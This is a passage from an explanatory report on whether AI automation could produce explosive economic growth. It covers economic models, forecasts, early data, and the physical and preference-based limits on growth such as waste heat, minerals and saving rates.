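The formula also leaves out two things that would make the gains larger. Software could take over tasks it doesn't do at all today, which would raise s well above 2%. And people who lose their work to machines can move to the tasks that remain. Suppose machines took over half of all human work, as in the middle row, and everyone displaced moved to the other half and did it as well as the people already there. With σ at 0.3, output would rise by about 48% instead of 19%. The same movement explains why, in one of the arguments for explosive growth, automating 90% of tasks could raise output a hundredfold, while the formula above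 gives only a tenfold rise.

Output can still grow fast on the way up to a ceiling. A twentyfold rise over twenty years is growth of 16% a year. But weak links prevent fast growth from continuing indefinitely, as long as σ is below one and some essential task stays with people.

### What past automation contributed

In Jones and Tonetti's model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Firms switch a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain from automation comes afterwards, because machines keep getting better at the task and people hardly do. For example, a graduate without a computer is probably not much better at inverting matrices today than a graduate was in 1950.

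This leads to a simple equation for total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour do not explain:

productivity growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × machines' lead over people

Baseline growth covers people getting better at their tasks, along with anything else that improves all tasks at once. Machines' lead is the difference between how fast machines and people improve. For American private business since 1950, the numbers are roughly

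1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

Separating the two terms requires the pace of automation, the only input here that official statistics don't supply. Jones and Tonetti estimated it using Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches and summarises sources. The tool listed tasks that had been essential to each industry throughout the period, then estimated what fraction of each task machines did in different years. By this measure, machines did about a third of the private sector's tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In an average year, machines took over 1.7% of the tasks still left to people.

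Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950 but machines and people had kept improving at their historical rates. The private sector would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023, so most of that growth depended on machines taking over new tasks. Better machines would have made the already automated tasks so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, instead of rising to 42%, and further improvements to those machines would have added little to growth.

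The 87% figure is uncertain. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1. More seriously, if the true pace of automation was half of what the AI tool reported, machines' lead over people could be as little as 0.1 percentage points a year, and the calculation would no longer show that automation mattered much. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it. The calculation also ignores that inventors would presumably have looked for other ways to raise output if automation had been frozen.

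If the finding holds, it supports both sides of the argument. Even extremely good machines do little for growth while confined to a fixed set of tasks, but an AI that moved quickly into new tasks would speed up the process that has produced most growth so far.

### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti also projected the model forward, adding the feedback loop between automation and research. They ran one simulation assuming that AI continues the historical trends of American private business, and another assuming that machines throughout the economy start to improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

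| | AI continues the past | Everything improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people, per year | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Tasks left to people that switch each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | over 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Income per person in 2060 | 13% above the current trend | infinite, unless some essential tasks always need people |

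In the slower simulation, almost nobody alive today would notice a break with the past. In the long run, growth explodes if machines can eventually do every task, but if 3% of tasks always need people, it falls back towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people themselves improve. The two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

Whether growth can settle at a constant rate depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ:

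Φ ≈ [people's rate of improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)] / initial growth of output

When machines never quite reach the last task, growth explodes if Φ is above one and eventually becomes constant if Φ is below one. With σ at 0.3 and initial output growth of 3%, Φ is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or just under one, in the slower simulation and (0.5 + 4/0.7)/3, or about two, in the faster one. With Jones and Tonetti's more exact value of 0.95 for the slower simulation, growth would settle at 19% a year, but only after a very long time. An automation rate of 2% instead of 1.7% would push Φ above one, and because a chatbot measured the rate, an error of that size can't be ruled out. The model gives much better support to the claim that weak links slow an acceleration than to any view about where growth ends up.

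### Could automation go much faster?

Advocates of fast growth can reply that both simulations take their initial pace of automation from history. At 1.7% a year, machines need about 41 years to take over half of the work that people still do, and at 4% they need 17. Automation speeds up within the simulations, but only as research gradually improves the machines. Software that could do any cognitive task might spread across offices much faster than combine harvesters spread across farms. Jones and Tonetti describe their two cases as extremes and say reality is likely to be a mix, but it isn't clear why the computer industry's past should be the upper limit on the pace of automation.

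Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, obtained far higher growth from the GATE model. With the default settings, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks, and growth passes 30% a year once AI has automated roughly 50% to 70% of them. Epoch's staff had expected explosive growth eventually, but were surprised that it began so long before full automation in the model.

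Such a result is possible even with weak links if automation is fast enough. Suppose σ is 0.5, machines do 30% of tasks without limit, and all the people who did those tasks move to the other 70%. Output then roughly doubles, since (1/0.7)² is about 2.04. If this takes 40 years, it adds 1.8 percentage points to annual growth. Over ten years it adds 7 points, and over four years nearly 20. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the speed of automation, which researchers can measure, and less of it is about whether bottlenecks exist.

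Businesses would still need to adopt a capable system. In survey data used by Korinek and colleagues, 18% of American firms used AI in late 2025, and firms that adopt it generally use it for only some of their tasks. New technologies have historically taken decades to spread. GATE's result also comes from a model, not observation. A fast burst of growth from partial automation therefore seems possible, but it would require both very capable AI and unusually quick adoption by ordinary businesses.

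### Three scenarios for 2030

In a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, Korinek and colleagues turn such assumptions into figures for the American economy. Charles Jones is one of them, so the scenarios have much in common with the weak-links model above. They start by multiplying the share of tasks AI can help with by the share of cases in which people use it. In mid-2026 these were about 14% and 10%, so AI was involved in 1.4% of the work people do. By 2030 that 1.4% rises to 4% in the modest scenario, 12% in the substantial one and 30% in the extreme one.

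In the modest scenario, AI raises productivity by 35% on the tasks it affects, and half of its use replaces people while half helps them. In the extreme scenario, it more than doubles productivity, 90% of its use replaces people, and no new tasks appear for those who lose their jobs.

| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of GDP | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
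| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Wages in cognitive work compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other work compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

The last row shows the effect of weak links. When cognitive work becomes cheap, electricians, carers and drivers become the scarce input, so their pay rises by a third in the extreme scenario. Unemployment rises so much because displaced office workers cannot fill those jobs quickly.

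The extreme scenario implies that machines take over about 9% of the tasks still left to people each year, more than twice the initial pace in Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation. That difference in speed explains much of the gap between 2.5% growth in 2075 and 15% growth in 2030, both of which appear in work by the same economist. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios.

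The results also depend on how quickly businesses can add capital, mainly computing equipment. If capital is hard to add, GDP in the extreme scenario ends up 21% above the path without AI, and the average wage ends up 9% below it. If businesses can get as much capital as they want at the usual cost, GDP is 43% higher and the average wage is 30% higher. The model leaves out robots, financial crises and any fall in spending by people who lose their jobs. In the model, AI also speeds up research very little, because research still needs physical work. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030, which Korinek and colleagues regard as probably a lower bound.

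### Work that growth can do without

In Jones and Tonetti's model, every task is essential. The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, drops this assumption and distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work must keep increasing for output to keep growing. Supplementary work adds to output, but the economy could grow without limit even if the amount of that work stayed fixed.

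Jones and Tonetti list work that people may keep for decades, including sport, rewiring a renovated building and helping someone with dementia through a confused night. On Restrepo's account, these do not all matter equally for growth. Electricity supply is plausibly a bottleneck because nearly everything else needs it. If only people could rewire buildings, a shortage of electricians could hold up factories and data centres. Professional sport is plausibly supplementary, since a fixed number of footballers would hold up only football.

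Restrepo assumes that AGI makes it possible to do every kind of work with enough computing power. As computing power expands, the remaining bottlenecks become so valuable that automating them is always worth the cost, and eventually machines do all of them. People may still do some supplementary work. Output then rises in proportion to the total of computing power and human labour, which one can write in simplified form as

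Y = A × (C + hL)

C is computing power, L is the number of workers, h is the computing power it takes to replace one worker, and A converts the total into output. Suppose C equals hL at first and then grows by 30% a year, while L stays constant. Output grows by 15% in the first year. Ten years later, computing power is about fourteen times the human contribution, and output grows by 28% a year. In the long run, output grows as fast as computing power. A worker still earns what the equivalent computing power would earn, but the labour share in this example falls from half to 7% over the ten years and keeps falling towards zero.

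Opponents of explosive growth therefore need to identify a job that machines cannot do and that the rest of the economy cannot grow without. A job that people will always do may not meet the second condition, because it may be supplementary. Restrepo's result describes where an economy ends up, but not when it gets there. For physical work, "computing power" also has to include robots and the energy that runs them, so growth can follow computing power only if those expand as well.

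### Five conditions for double-digit growth

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept much of the case for rapid progress in AI and still expect fairly ordinary growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. They also agree that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion in output with innocent-looking numbers. But they consider growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years "extremely unlikely" in advanced economies, and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They argue that double-digit growth would need all of the following:

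1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make.
3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. Cyber incidents driven by AI do not destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology advances explosively.

GDP growth is an average across industries, weighted by how much people spend on each. An industry that receives 20% of spending and grows by 50% a year adds ten percentage points to growth. If its products become so cheap that it receives only 2%, the same 50% adds one point. Spending moves towards whatever remains expensive, such as jobs too messy to automate, scarce physical inputs, and services that customers want from a person. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who observed that industries with slow productivity growth tend to take up a growing share of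 the economy.

A shortage of buyers could hold growth back even if every machine worked. In the 2026 essay, Jones also connects weak links to the danger of cyber incidents. If output depends on the weakest link, breaking one link can be extremely damaging, and an AI that is superhuman at programming could help someone break into the financial system. Weak links could therefore delay the benefits of AI and bring some of its dangers sooner.

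Moll and Imas's five conditions give a good list of ways in which fast growth could fail, but a year or two of double-digit growth could happen without all five, although sustaining it for decades would be much harder. The condition about research looks too strong, because machines that build machines could raise output quickly even if technology improved slowly. The extreme scenario for 2030 also has growth of 15%, even though faster research contributes almost nothing and AI is involved in only 30% of human work. That scenario does assume willing buyers and no disasters.

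The conditions are also related to each other, since AI good enough to automate the whole economy would very probably be good at research too. This makes all of them more likely to hold together than if they were independent. Five independent conditions with a 70% chance each would all hold only 17% of the time.

Moll has bet against explosive growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which the parties agreed on the social network X in August. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if inflation-adjusted American GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Otherwise, Moll and Andrew Ho win. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession would not qualify. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 and Moll's side $240,000, which implies a 20% probability of such growth. *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven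 Growth* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, leans towards Moll's side but treats the disagreement as genuine.

Each side's actual estimate may be far from the 20% dividing line. MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen probably believe the chance is well above 20%, because the winnings would matter less to them in a world where most things are cheaper and they may already be rich. The growth rate needed to win is also only half the usual threshold for explosive growth, and the extreme scenario's 15.4% would be just enough.

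### Growth so far, and what forecasters expect

None of this acceleration is visible yet in overall growth. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, said in October 2026 that spending on AI was holding world growth near 3% (Stan, 2026, *IMF says AI investment is keeping global growth near 3%*). That rate is slightly below the average since 2000.

The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate the boom's effect on US GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. But America imports about three quarters of what this money buys, and imports do not count towards its GDP, so the building boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Rising share prices, which make households richer and more willing to spend, brought the total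 to about 0.6%. The imports do count towards world GDP, because other countries produce them, and Asian hardware makers have gained the most.

Furman's figures measure the effect of spending on AI, and give little evidence of what AI itself can do. Building data centres that nobody used would raise GDP in the same way. If the boom ended and the share gains disappeared, the model predicts that growth would drop by about half a percentage point in the following year. The estimate leaves out any gain in productivity, and Furman calls the signs of such a gain "debatable and not large".

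Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve came to a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026). They find that AI use is spreading rapidly but that most firms use it lightly or not at all. They judge its effect on productivity to be small so far, and think the recent pickup in productivity growth probably has causes older than generative AI. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson instead thinks that productivity growth doubled in 2025 because AI had reached a "harvest phase", as Ma (2026) reported in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. The idea is that a new technology first lowers measured productivity, while firms spend time and money reorganising around it, and later raises it. That pattern is plausible, but one year of strong growth is not enough to tell whether AI or older causes explain the pickup.

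The evidence from the labour market is no clearer. American unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and Anthropic economist Peter McCrory found that it had not risen faster among people whose work the company's AI model, Claude, often automates.

Forecasts of growth vary far more than the data do. Moll and Imas quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on growth of 10% to 15% a year, the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner on 30% or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas on an economy that doubles, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100% a year. They also cite the economist Tom Cunningham's collection of forecasts for 2025 to 2035, in which AI insiders commonly predict double-digit growth. By contrast, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon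 Bunel, who question some of his data choices, estimate 0.7 points.

Less prominent forecasters disagree less. In results from March 2026, the median academic economist, AI company employee, AI policy researcher, highly accurate forecaster and member of the public all expected major advances in AI by 2030 and American growth of about 2.5% a year. The AI company employees' forecast suggests that most people in the industry do not expect the 10% or 30% growth of the famous predictions, at least for this decade.

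However, people's views about AI may be inconsistent with their views about growth. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do by 2030, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save. From these answers, the model predicts median growth of 5.3% in 2030, about twice what the public expected when asked about growth directly. Either the model overestimates AI's productivity, or people haven't worked out what their expectations about AI imply for growth.

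Slow growth in 2026 is consistent with all three scenarios for 2030, because they start from the same point in mid-2026 and diverge mostly after 2027. The share of work involving AI should distinguish them earlier than GDP does. On the paths Korinek and colleagues assume, AI would be involved in about 2% of human work at the start of 2028 in the modest scenario, 4% in the substantial one and 7% to 8% in the extreme one.

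## Physical limits and how soon fast growth would reach them

Any growth in energy use runs into physical limits if it continues long enough. Faster growth mainly brings the date forward. People use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface, as Trammell and Korinek note. If energy use grows at a rate g, it catches up with the sunlight after

years = ln 5,000 / ln(1 + g)

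At 2% growth, reaching the limit would take 8.52 / 0.0198, or about 430 years. At 10% it would take 89 years, and at 30% it would take 32. This assumes that energy use grows as fast as output, which somewhat overstates the historical link. The exact size of a limit makes little difference when growth is this fast. If the gap were ten times as wide, 30% growth would close it only nine years later.

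### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it comes from coal, uranium or fusion, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer planet radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. The physicist Thomas Murphy uses this to estimate how hot the Earth would get. In slightly rearranged form, the equation from Murphy (2022), *Limits to economic growth*, is

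T = [(S + H) / k]^(1/4) + 33

T is the average surface temperature in kelvin, S is the sunlight the Earth absorbs (about 240 watts per square metre of surface), H is waste heat in the same units, k is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸), and 33 is the warming from greenhouse gases. People now use about 18 terawatts (trillion watts). Spread over the whole planet, that makes H 0.035, and T comes to 288 kelvin, or 15°C. If energy use rose a hundredfold, H would be 3.5 and the Earth would warm by about 0.9°C. The real warming would probably be greater, because the equation leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour in warmer air. Doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide traps a similar amount of heat, and climate scientists expect that to cause about 3°C of warming.

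Murphy calculates that energy use growing by 2.3% a year would heat Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, a reply to Murphy by Abbot and Malani (2025), uses a more realistic threshold, the runaway greenhouse, in which evaporating water traps ever more heat. In climate models, this happens when sunlight is 10% to 21% stronger than today. Waste heat would have the same effect at roughly 700 to 1,400 times today's energy use, which growth of 30% a year would reach in 25 to 28 years. At that pace, even blocking all sunlight would postpone the threshold by less than a decade.

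Solar power on the ground adds less heat than other sources, because the sunlight would have arrived anyway. Panels still add some heat by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected, as Discover Magazine's *How Heat Death Threatens Earth, Even If We Achieve Net Zero* explains, drawing on the work of Balbi and Lingam. Power beamed down from satellites would add its full amount to the Earth's heat. Balbi and Lingam's *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) finds that persistent exponential growth in energy use eventually makes an Earth-like planet uninhabitable, whether the energy comes from a star or from the planet itself.

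### Land

Sunlight is plentiful but thinly spread, so collecting it takes a lot of surface area and equipment. *The Physics of Sustainability* (2025) treats this as a basic constraint on any economy without fossil fuels. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, from a 2026 series by the researcher Damon Binder, estimates that solar panels covering all the world's land would produce 6,000 terawatts, about 330 times what people use now. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* puts the limit for solar power on Earth at about 3,000 times today's energy use, which would require panels over much of the ocean too. If energy use grew 30% a year, it would reach the higher limit about eight years after the lower one.

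Nobody would want panels on every field and forest. Leaving two thirds of the land free would make Binder's limit arrive about four years sooner at 30% growth. The last column of the table shows an economy that doubles every year.

| Point reached | Energy use compared with today | 2% growth | 10% growth | 30% growth | Doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms the Earth by about 1°C, before feedbacks | 100 times | 233 years | 48 years | 18 years | 7 years |
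| Output of solar panels on all land | 330 times | 293 years | 61 years | 22 years | 8 years |
| Runaway greenhouse from waste heat | 700 to 1,400 times | 330 to 370 years | 68 to 76 years | 25 to 28 years | 9 to 10 years |
| All sunlight reaching the surface | 5,000 times | 430 years | 89 years | 32 years | 12 years |

### Minerals

Minerals differ from energy because using them doesn't destroy them. Pueyo (2018) argues in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* that sufficiently advanced technology could use energy to recover even dispersed minerals, so energy would be the only resource limit. Trammell and Korinek make a similar point about the rare-earth metals used in electronics, which occur at low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust.

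Extracting metal from lower-grade ore can take much more energy, though. The average grade of copper ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today, and halving the grade means crushing twice as much rock for the same amount of copper. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder estimates that an economy five times today's size would be mining ore with 0.25% copper and would need twice as much mining equipment per tonne of copper. At ten times today's size, the grade would be about 0.15%. Below roughly 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains. Its atoms are dispersed within the minerals of ordinary rock, and extracting them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

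Manufacturers could replace most copper wiring with aluminium, which makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Iron, the main metal in machinery, is abundant enough for an economy ten times as large as today's. Binder calculates that worsening ores would lower the maximum growth rate of a robot economy from 79% to about 77% a year, continuously compounded. The estimate covers only the first few doublings, and an economy that doubled every year would be more than ten times today's size within four years.

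Oil would run short much sooner. People have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and building a second copy of today's capital stock would use up most of the rest. Gas could last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal could last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

### How fast a robot economy could double

When machines do all the work, growth depends on how quickly mines, factories and power stations can produce more of themselves. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates this from the American government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. For a single industry that reinvested everything, the calculation would be

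growth rate = (1 − materials − wear) / capital

with each term measured per dollar of yearly output. Suppose a dollar of output uses up 50 cents of materials and wears out 10 cents of equipment, and that producing it takes 80 cents' worth of buildings and machines. The remaining 40 cents can then enlarge the capital stock by half each year. With about 400 industries, the calculation also finds the mix that grows fastest, which has far more machinery and metal production than today's economy.

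Binder's calculation includes robots at $30,000 each, the computers that run them, costlier mining, and average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. The economy then doubles every 1.2 years if factories run at the pace they could sustain in a national emergency, and every nine months if they never stop. The 1.2 years becomes about 2.2 if people consume part of the output. Replacing fossil fuels at today's costs also lengthens the doubling time, to nearer two years than one. Calculations for other rich countries give similar results, and *The Industrial Explosion* also concludes that fully automated factories could replicate about once a year with current physical technology.

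Construction delays slow growth less than one might expect. Building a factory for two years would take longer than one doubling, but Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Builders also add materials gradually, so the average delay between adding materials and starting production is about half the construction time.

These figures give the maximum growth rate of an economy already designed for growth. Today's economy has few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them, so Binder expects the first doubling of total output to take several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in the next two. The industry averages could also hide a shortage of one crucial machine. One reader of the series objected that advanced chip-making, with its long lead times, might face such a shortage. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required,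 but had not studied the sector in detail. The estimates support a range of doubling times, from one to a few years, better than any single figure, and they all assume that AI and robots can already replace workers.

New technology could make the doubling times much shorter. A power source can multiply only as fast as it generates the energy used to build it, which takes today's large solar plants about a year. Most of their mass is there so that they can last 25 years outdoors. In Part 4, Binder describes a system of thin panels that last only one year, with storage and a thousand kilometres of power lines, and finds that it would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days. Allowing for the factories and their delays, such a system could double every 16 days.

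At that speed, energy use would grow 5,000-fold in under seven months. But the design depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. Energy is also only one constraint. In Binder's model of current technology, making energy free would raise the economy's maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Robots and chips need longer supply chains than solar panels, so a two-week doubling time for the whole economy is much more speculative than a one-year doubling time.

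### More value from each unit of energy

Output can grow faster than energy use, which economists call decoupling. Abbot and Malani break down the world's record from 1965 to 2020 like this:

energy growth = population growth + growth in output per person − growth in output per unit of energy

2.07% = 1.54% + 1.73% − 1.20%

So energy use grew more slowly than output, but it still grew. The world's material footprint, however, has grown at the same pace as GDP since the Industrial Revolution, according to Scientific American's *The Delusion of Infinite Economic Growth*. National figures can also overstate decoupling in rich countries. Murphy cites a study of Switzerland in which much of the apparent decoupling came from moving industry abroad.

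Energy efficiency gains at the historical pace of 1.2% a year would help a slow-growing economy far more than a fast-growing one. With output growing at 2% a year, they would extend the time until energy use matches the sunlight reaching Earth's surface from 430 years to about 1,080. With output growing at 30%, they would extend it from 32 years to 34. AI might speed up efficiency gains too, but even gains of 12% a year would extend the 32 years only to 57, and by then each unit of energy would have to produce over 600 times as much output as it does today.

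Most equipment has far less room for improvement than that. Electric motors are already 80% to 90% efficient, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light. The best iron and aluminium plants use about twice the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows.

Computing is much further from its physical limit. Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is now Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the computer. This minimum, known as Landauer's limit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, include it among the constraints that could rule out runaway AI progress. The AI servers in Binder's model use about 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, roughly 140 million times as much. If each operation erases a hundred bits, computers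 could still become about a million times more efficient before reaching the limit. At 30% improvement a year, that would take 53 years. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle become even more efficient.

### Expansion into space

Moving industry into space would remove its waste heat from Earth, and Abbot and Malani point out that people could stay on Earth. Forethought estimates that solar power collected in space within this solar system could reach a billion times the Earth-based maximum. But at 30% annual growth, a billionfold increase would take only 79 years, and at one doubling a year it would take 30.

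Beyond the solar system, the speed of light limits growth. A civilisation expanding in every direction at a constant speed reaches a volume proportional to the cube of the time since it set out, so

growth rate of reachable resources = 3 / t

After 100 years of expansion through space, a civilization's resources can grow by at most about 3% a year. After 1,000 years, the limit is 0.3%, and it keeps falling, so any constant growth rate, however small, eventually exceeds it. The true limit is lower, because the galaxy is a fairly thin disc and nothing with mass can travel at the speed of light. Recycling matter doesn't remove the limit. *Exponentials vs the Universe* identifies the final scarce resource as negentropy, the physical order that every irreversible process uses up.

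### Can GDP grow forever on constant throughput?

If energy and material use stopped growing, GDP might still rise because people got better services from the same resources. Murphy thinks this could continue only for a while. Suppose physical goods make up half of the economy when their production stops growing, and total output keeps growing tenfold each century. Their share would fall to 5% after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food and energy would then be almost free, even though people need them to live and their supply could no longer increase. Murphy calls this ludicrous, since one person could afford to buy up the whole supply and raise the price. If physical goods never fell below a quarter of the economy, total output could at most double after physical growth ended.

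This argument leaves out the possibility that physical goods become more expensive as people get richer. Suppose people always spend 5% of their income on a fixed supply of energy and materials, and the services they buy with the other 95% improve by 2% a year. Real GDP then grows by about 1.9% a year indefinitely, and energy never becomes free. This example assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of one between physical goods and everything else. If σ is below one, people spend a growing share of their income on the scarce physical goods, and GDP approaches a ceiling even though services keep improving. Murphy's conclusion therefore depends on σ being below one, which seems plausible for food and basic energy but is hard to know for an economy centuries from now.

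Abbot and Malani find that income per person could grow by 1.2% a year with constant energy use and population if past efficiency gains continued. In their fuller model, plausible assumptions lead either to a heat limit within a few hundred years or to none at all, and they see a real possibility of growth lasting for a thousand years or more. At 1.2% a year, a thousand years of growth would require about 150,000 times as much value from each unit of energy. Better motors and lamps could supply very little of that increase, so nearly all of it would have to come from computing and from services that people value more highly. Murphy notes in UC San Diego's *Outer Limits Diminishing Resources* that virtual goods also need physical computers and power.

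Nobody has shown that GDP must stop growing when throughput does, but past data offer support only for slow growth in that case. Explosive growth on constant throughput would require the value produced per unit of energy to rise by 30% a year, 25 times the historical rate.

### A burst followed by a plateau

Fast growth after full automation would therefore be temporary. If energy use could rise a thousandfold and each unit of energy could produce ten times as much value, output could grow 10,000-fold. That would take 35 years at 30% growth, or just over 13 years at one doubling a year. After that, growth would depend on further gains from efficiency, more valuable services and expansion into space. If those gains ran out, the economy would reach a physically imposed steady state. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* also argues that future growth rates must fall close to zero.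 Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that growth would accelerate only temporarily for economic reasons, mainly diminishing returns and the need for consumers, and that it is unlikely ever to reach a sustained 30%.

The change from fast to slow growth might not be smooth. An economy that doubles every year and uses half of what a limit allows is one year away from that limit. The oceans also take decades to warm fully, so the damage from waste heat would lag behind the construction that caused it. The 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* found a similar problem in its simulations, most of which ended in collapse before 2100 because people responded too late to scarcity and pollution. Very fast growth would make any such delay more dangerous. Critics objected that the report neglected improvements in productivity, while Murphy thinks it is too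 early to call its results wrong.

These limits still leave plenty of room for abundance. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take somewhat more than ten times today's physical output. Growth of 30% a year would produce a tenfold increase in about nine years, well before waste heat or a shortage of sunlight became the main obstacle.

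## How saving, satiation and a taste for human service set the growth rate

Technology and physical limits set the fastest pace at which an economy could grow, but people have to want that growth enough to give up some consumption now. A machine that is building another machine cannot cook dinner or build a house at the same time, and owners who already live very well may prefer dinners and houses to more machines. If they spend on things that machines cannot multiply, that spending adds little to measured growth.

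### The saver's rule

Economists describe the choice between consuming now and saving for later with two numbers. The discount rate (δ) is how much less people value wellbeing a year from now than wellbeing today. The curvature of utility (η) is how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. Someone who consumes c values one more unit at c^(−η), so if η is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra unit.

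Suppose that capital earns a return r after wear and tear. Someone who invests one unit today will have e^r units in a year, with continuous compounding. Saving more is worthwhile as long as those later units, after discounting, are worth more than the unit given up. The best plan makes the two equal:

c₀^(−η) = e^(r − δ) × c₁^(−η)

Here c₀ is consumption now and c₁ is consumption in a year. Solving for growth gives

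growth of consumption = (r − δ) / η

People save more when the return is high and less when they are impatient. High curvature also reduces saving, because extra consumption is worth little to a much richer future self. The table uses a discount rate of 2% and a return of 50%, which is plausible if machines can build machines.

| η | Value of an extra unit after consumption doubles | Growth of consumption | Share of income saved |
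|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | half as much | 48% | 96% |
| 2 | a quarter as much | 24% | 48% |
| 10 | about a thousandth as much | 4.8% | about 10% |

The same machines can therefore support explosive or fairly ordinary growth, depending on human preferences. The last column assumes that r stays constant and that all income comes from capital, as nearly all of it would after full automation. If people kept saving 20% of their income, as Western countries have in the past, growth would be 10%, which corresponds to an η of 4.8.

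Full automation could raise or lower saving. A higher return on capital increases the reward for saving, but it also makes owners richer, which lets them consume more now. Income would also shift from workers to owners. Trammell and Korinek note that people who live mainly on wages currently save less than people who live on capital, so this shift should raise saving. Other economists have studied the opposite case, in which impatient retirees own most of the capital.

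Trammell and Korinek show that if technology keeps raising r while η stays below some fixed ceiling, saving still cannot fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating. Suppose η is 10, and r starts at 50% and rises by 2% a year. Consumption grows by 4.8% a year at first, by about 10% a year after 35 years and by 20% a year after 70. To prevent this acceleration, η would have to rise without limit as people get richer, and rise quickly enough.

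But this result is about the long run, and a high constant η could still matter a great deal. In the example, consumption reaches 10,000 times its starting level after about 78 years, and growth is still below 24%. If limits on energy and waste heat stopped the economy at roughly that size, growth would never reach the 30% threshold for explosive growth.

### How much capital savers will supply

Rearranging the rule gives the return that savers require before they will fund a given growth rate:

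r = δ + η × growth of consumption

Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, used this equation to work out what could make an economy grow explosively. He argued that evolution has largely fixed both preferences. A child shares half of a parent's genes, so natural selection should favour parents who value resources for a child a generation from now half as much as resources for themselves today. That implies a δ of about 3% a year. Selection should also favour an η of about 1, at least for risks that affect everyone at once.

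In Hanson's figures, investors keep only half of what their investments yield, because other people copy their ideas or benefit in other ways. With population growth of 1.4% a year, the model gives the following results.

| Share of the world's capital used to make more capital | Return that savers require | Growth of consumption per person |
|---|---|---|
| 34% (Hanson's estimate for 1995) | 5% | 2% |
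| 45% | 16% | 13% |
| 49% | 80% | 77% |

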